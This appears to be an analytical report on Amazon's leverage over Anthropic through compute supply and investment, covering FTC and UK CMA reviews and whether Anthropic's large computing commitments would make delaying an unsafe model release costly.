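In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as EconoTimes reported. All three also supply it with computing power.

Amazon's strongest leverage over Anthropic comes from supplying it with computing capacity. AWS probably accounted for about 30% of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026, if KeyBanc's assumption about AWS's share was right. Amazon also controls how quickly it finishes new capacity, and therefore how soon Anthropic can draw on the rest of the financing facility.

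Amazon also learns a great deal about Anthropic's business. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company regularly received potentially sensitive financial and business information from its partner. At least one tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' models and used the results in business decisions. Amazon could do such tracking on Bedrock, where it sells both Claude and its own Nova models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI products through pricing or access to computing power.

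*Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that in June 2026 Andy Jassy told the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Claude Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks. The government then ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for every customer. If the report is right, one conversation affected Anthropic's products more than Amazon's votes could have. The report doesn't show that Amazon was trying to weaken a competitor, since AWS also lost a model it was selling.

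Amazon has good reasons not to use its leverage too harshly. Harming Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's stake and hurt the best advertisement for Trainium, so a threat to cut off computing power would not be very believable. Amazon could more easily apply pressure in small ways, such as by giving another customer the first chips from a new building, as far as its contracts allow.

### Whether Anthropic could move its work

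Anthropic has more alternatives than most AI developers. It already runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and the minimum it must pay Amazon is only 12% of what it has promised to pay suppliers. If Amazon's terms became unattractive, Anthropic could place most of its new work with Google, Microsoft or SpaceX.

Moving existing work away from Amazon would be much harder. If Anthropic shifted $11 billion of computing a year to Google, it would have to pay Google and would still owe Amazon the same minimum. It would also need about a gigawatt of other chips to replace its million Trainium2 chips, and every large cloud company is short of capacity.

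Software also makes it harder to leave Amazon's cloud. The FTC staff noted that Neuron, the software for programming Trainium, works only with Amazon's AI chips. They cited OpenAI as an example of how long a move can take. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be working on it 17 months later. Anthropic could probably move faster because it already maintains versions of Claude for other chips.

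The staff also cited a concern that Trainium would tie Anthropic to AWS because Amazon did not supply the chips to other companies' data centers. That problem should ease in 2027, when Amazon plans to start selling the chips for use outside AWS.

Anthropic therefore depends heavily on Amazon for the next year or two but has more freedom to choose where it expands after that. It would lose some of this freedom if it used the full 5 gigawatts, which would probably make Amazon its largest supplier.

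### The UK decision

The CMA can review a partnership as a merger if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other and the deal passes a size test. In 2024, the partnership could pass that test if Anthropic's UK revenue exceeded £70 million or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

The CMA's mergers team initially saw a reasonable chance that the case would qualify for an in-depth investigation. But the CMA closed the case on September 27, 2024, because the partnership met neither size condition. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon denied having.

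The CMA explained that a contract for computing power or distribution could create such influence if it made the developer so dependent that the cloud company could affect its commercial policy. Rights to consult and advise could also count. In an earlier case, the CMA found that Microsoft's agreements with the French developer Mistral were not significant enough to create that dependency, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. In November 2024, the CMA decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either, as recorded in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

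The CMA did not assess whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic harmed competition, because Anthropic was too small, though the decision is sometimes called a clearance. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was $41 million, so its UK revenue was well below the £70 million threshold. Parliament has since raised the threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, and it would have passed the new threshold if just 3% of that came from the UK. A new case would probably depend on the question the CMA left open in 2024, and the April deal made Anthropic more reliant on Amazon's computing power.

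### The FTC staff report

The FTC required the five companies to hand over internal documents, which gave its staff a better view of the contracts than outsiders had. The study covers information the companies provided up to September 2024 and makes no finding that anyone broke the law.

The FTC staff found that the partnerships required AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the cloud company's own services. The staff called this "circular spending" and described it as a way for the investor to limit its losses. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

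According to press reports cited by the staff, Anthropic originally committed $4 billion to AWS over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. The April 2026 commitment is more than four times the new investment Amazon offered.

The study also supports reading Amazon's April investment and Anthropic's spending commitment together, although Amazon introduced the investment with the word "Separately." At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate, but the FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. The staff didn't identify that company, so this is not proof of Amazon's reasoning.

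The staff also described three possible effects on competition. Cloud companies might favor their partners when computing power or talent was scarce, developers might find it harder to switch suppliers, and cloud companies might learn sensitive information that their competitors could not get.

Two of the five commissioners objected to that part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it speculation based on a short, narrow study and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The objection to the predictions is fair, since the staff said that measuring the effect on competition was beyond their scope. But Ferguson voted to publish the report and did not dispute its description of the contracts, including the required cloud spending. He also wrote that the FTC should stop large technology companies from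 controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

Ferguson became the FTC's chair days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

### Whether anyone has reviewed the April terms

No competition authority appears to have announced a review of the April 2026 deal, though authorities can question companies without announcing it. Bologa's survey of AI competition cases, published on December 1, covers a reported FTC investigation of the chip designer Arm and American and European inquiries into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC did open an investigation of Anthropic in 2026, but it concerns possible harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

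The structure of Amazon's investment may help explain the lack of a review. US law generally requires companies to notify the authorities before they buy large amounts of voting stock, but it exempts nonvoting stock. In Britain, the CMA can send a deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion or of the important facts becoming known. That period ended in August if counted from the April announcement, but the CMA could argue for a later date because Anthropic disclosed the full spending commitment only in October.

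### Whether the bills make it harder to delay a model

Kahn reported that Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. If its staff found a new model unsafe, Anthropic would lose sales by delaying the release but would still have to pay most of its bills.

Anthropic's legal form allows it to accept that cost. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty helps protect directors from lawsuits by investors who lose money because of a safety decision, according to 凤凰网. However, it does not require a delay in any particular case, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it.

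Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would give up much for safety. In his reading of the S-1, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital said that Anthropic must grow substantially to meet its financial commitments, EconoTimes reported.

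In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. Votes alone may not settle the matter. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Anthropic's trust could face similar pressure, particularly from employees whose wealth depends on the share price.

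One reason for more confidence is Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic based its commitments on a low-growth scenario. Another is the company's cushion of about $237 billion after the listing and private placement.

In October, Anthropic's revenue run rate was rising by about $10 billion a month. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months and its revenue stopped growing in that time, it would lose about $5 billion in revenue compared with growth at that pace, or 2% of its cash. If growth then resumed at the same pace but revenue never caught up, it would lose another $30 billion over the following year. The Amazon minimum for the three months would be only $2.75 billion.

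Anthropic could therefore withstand a short delay. The government kept Fable 5 offline for about three weeks from June 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. Anthropic had also risked sales by requiring Fable customers to let it keep their data for safety checks, a rule that some of them called unacceptable.

A pause of a year or more would be much harder, especially after September 2027, when Anthropic's payments to suppliers rise to an average of about $117 billion a year. Competition could make even a short delay difficult, because customers can move to another developer's model within weeks. Anthropic would face that pressure even without the Amazon contract, but its fixed bills leave it less time to win those customers back.
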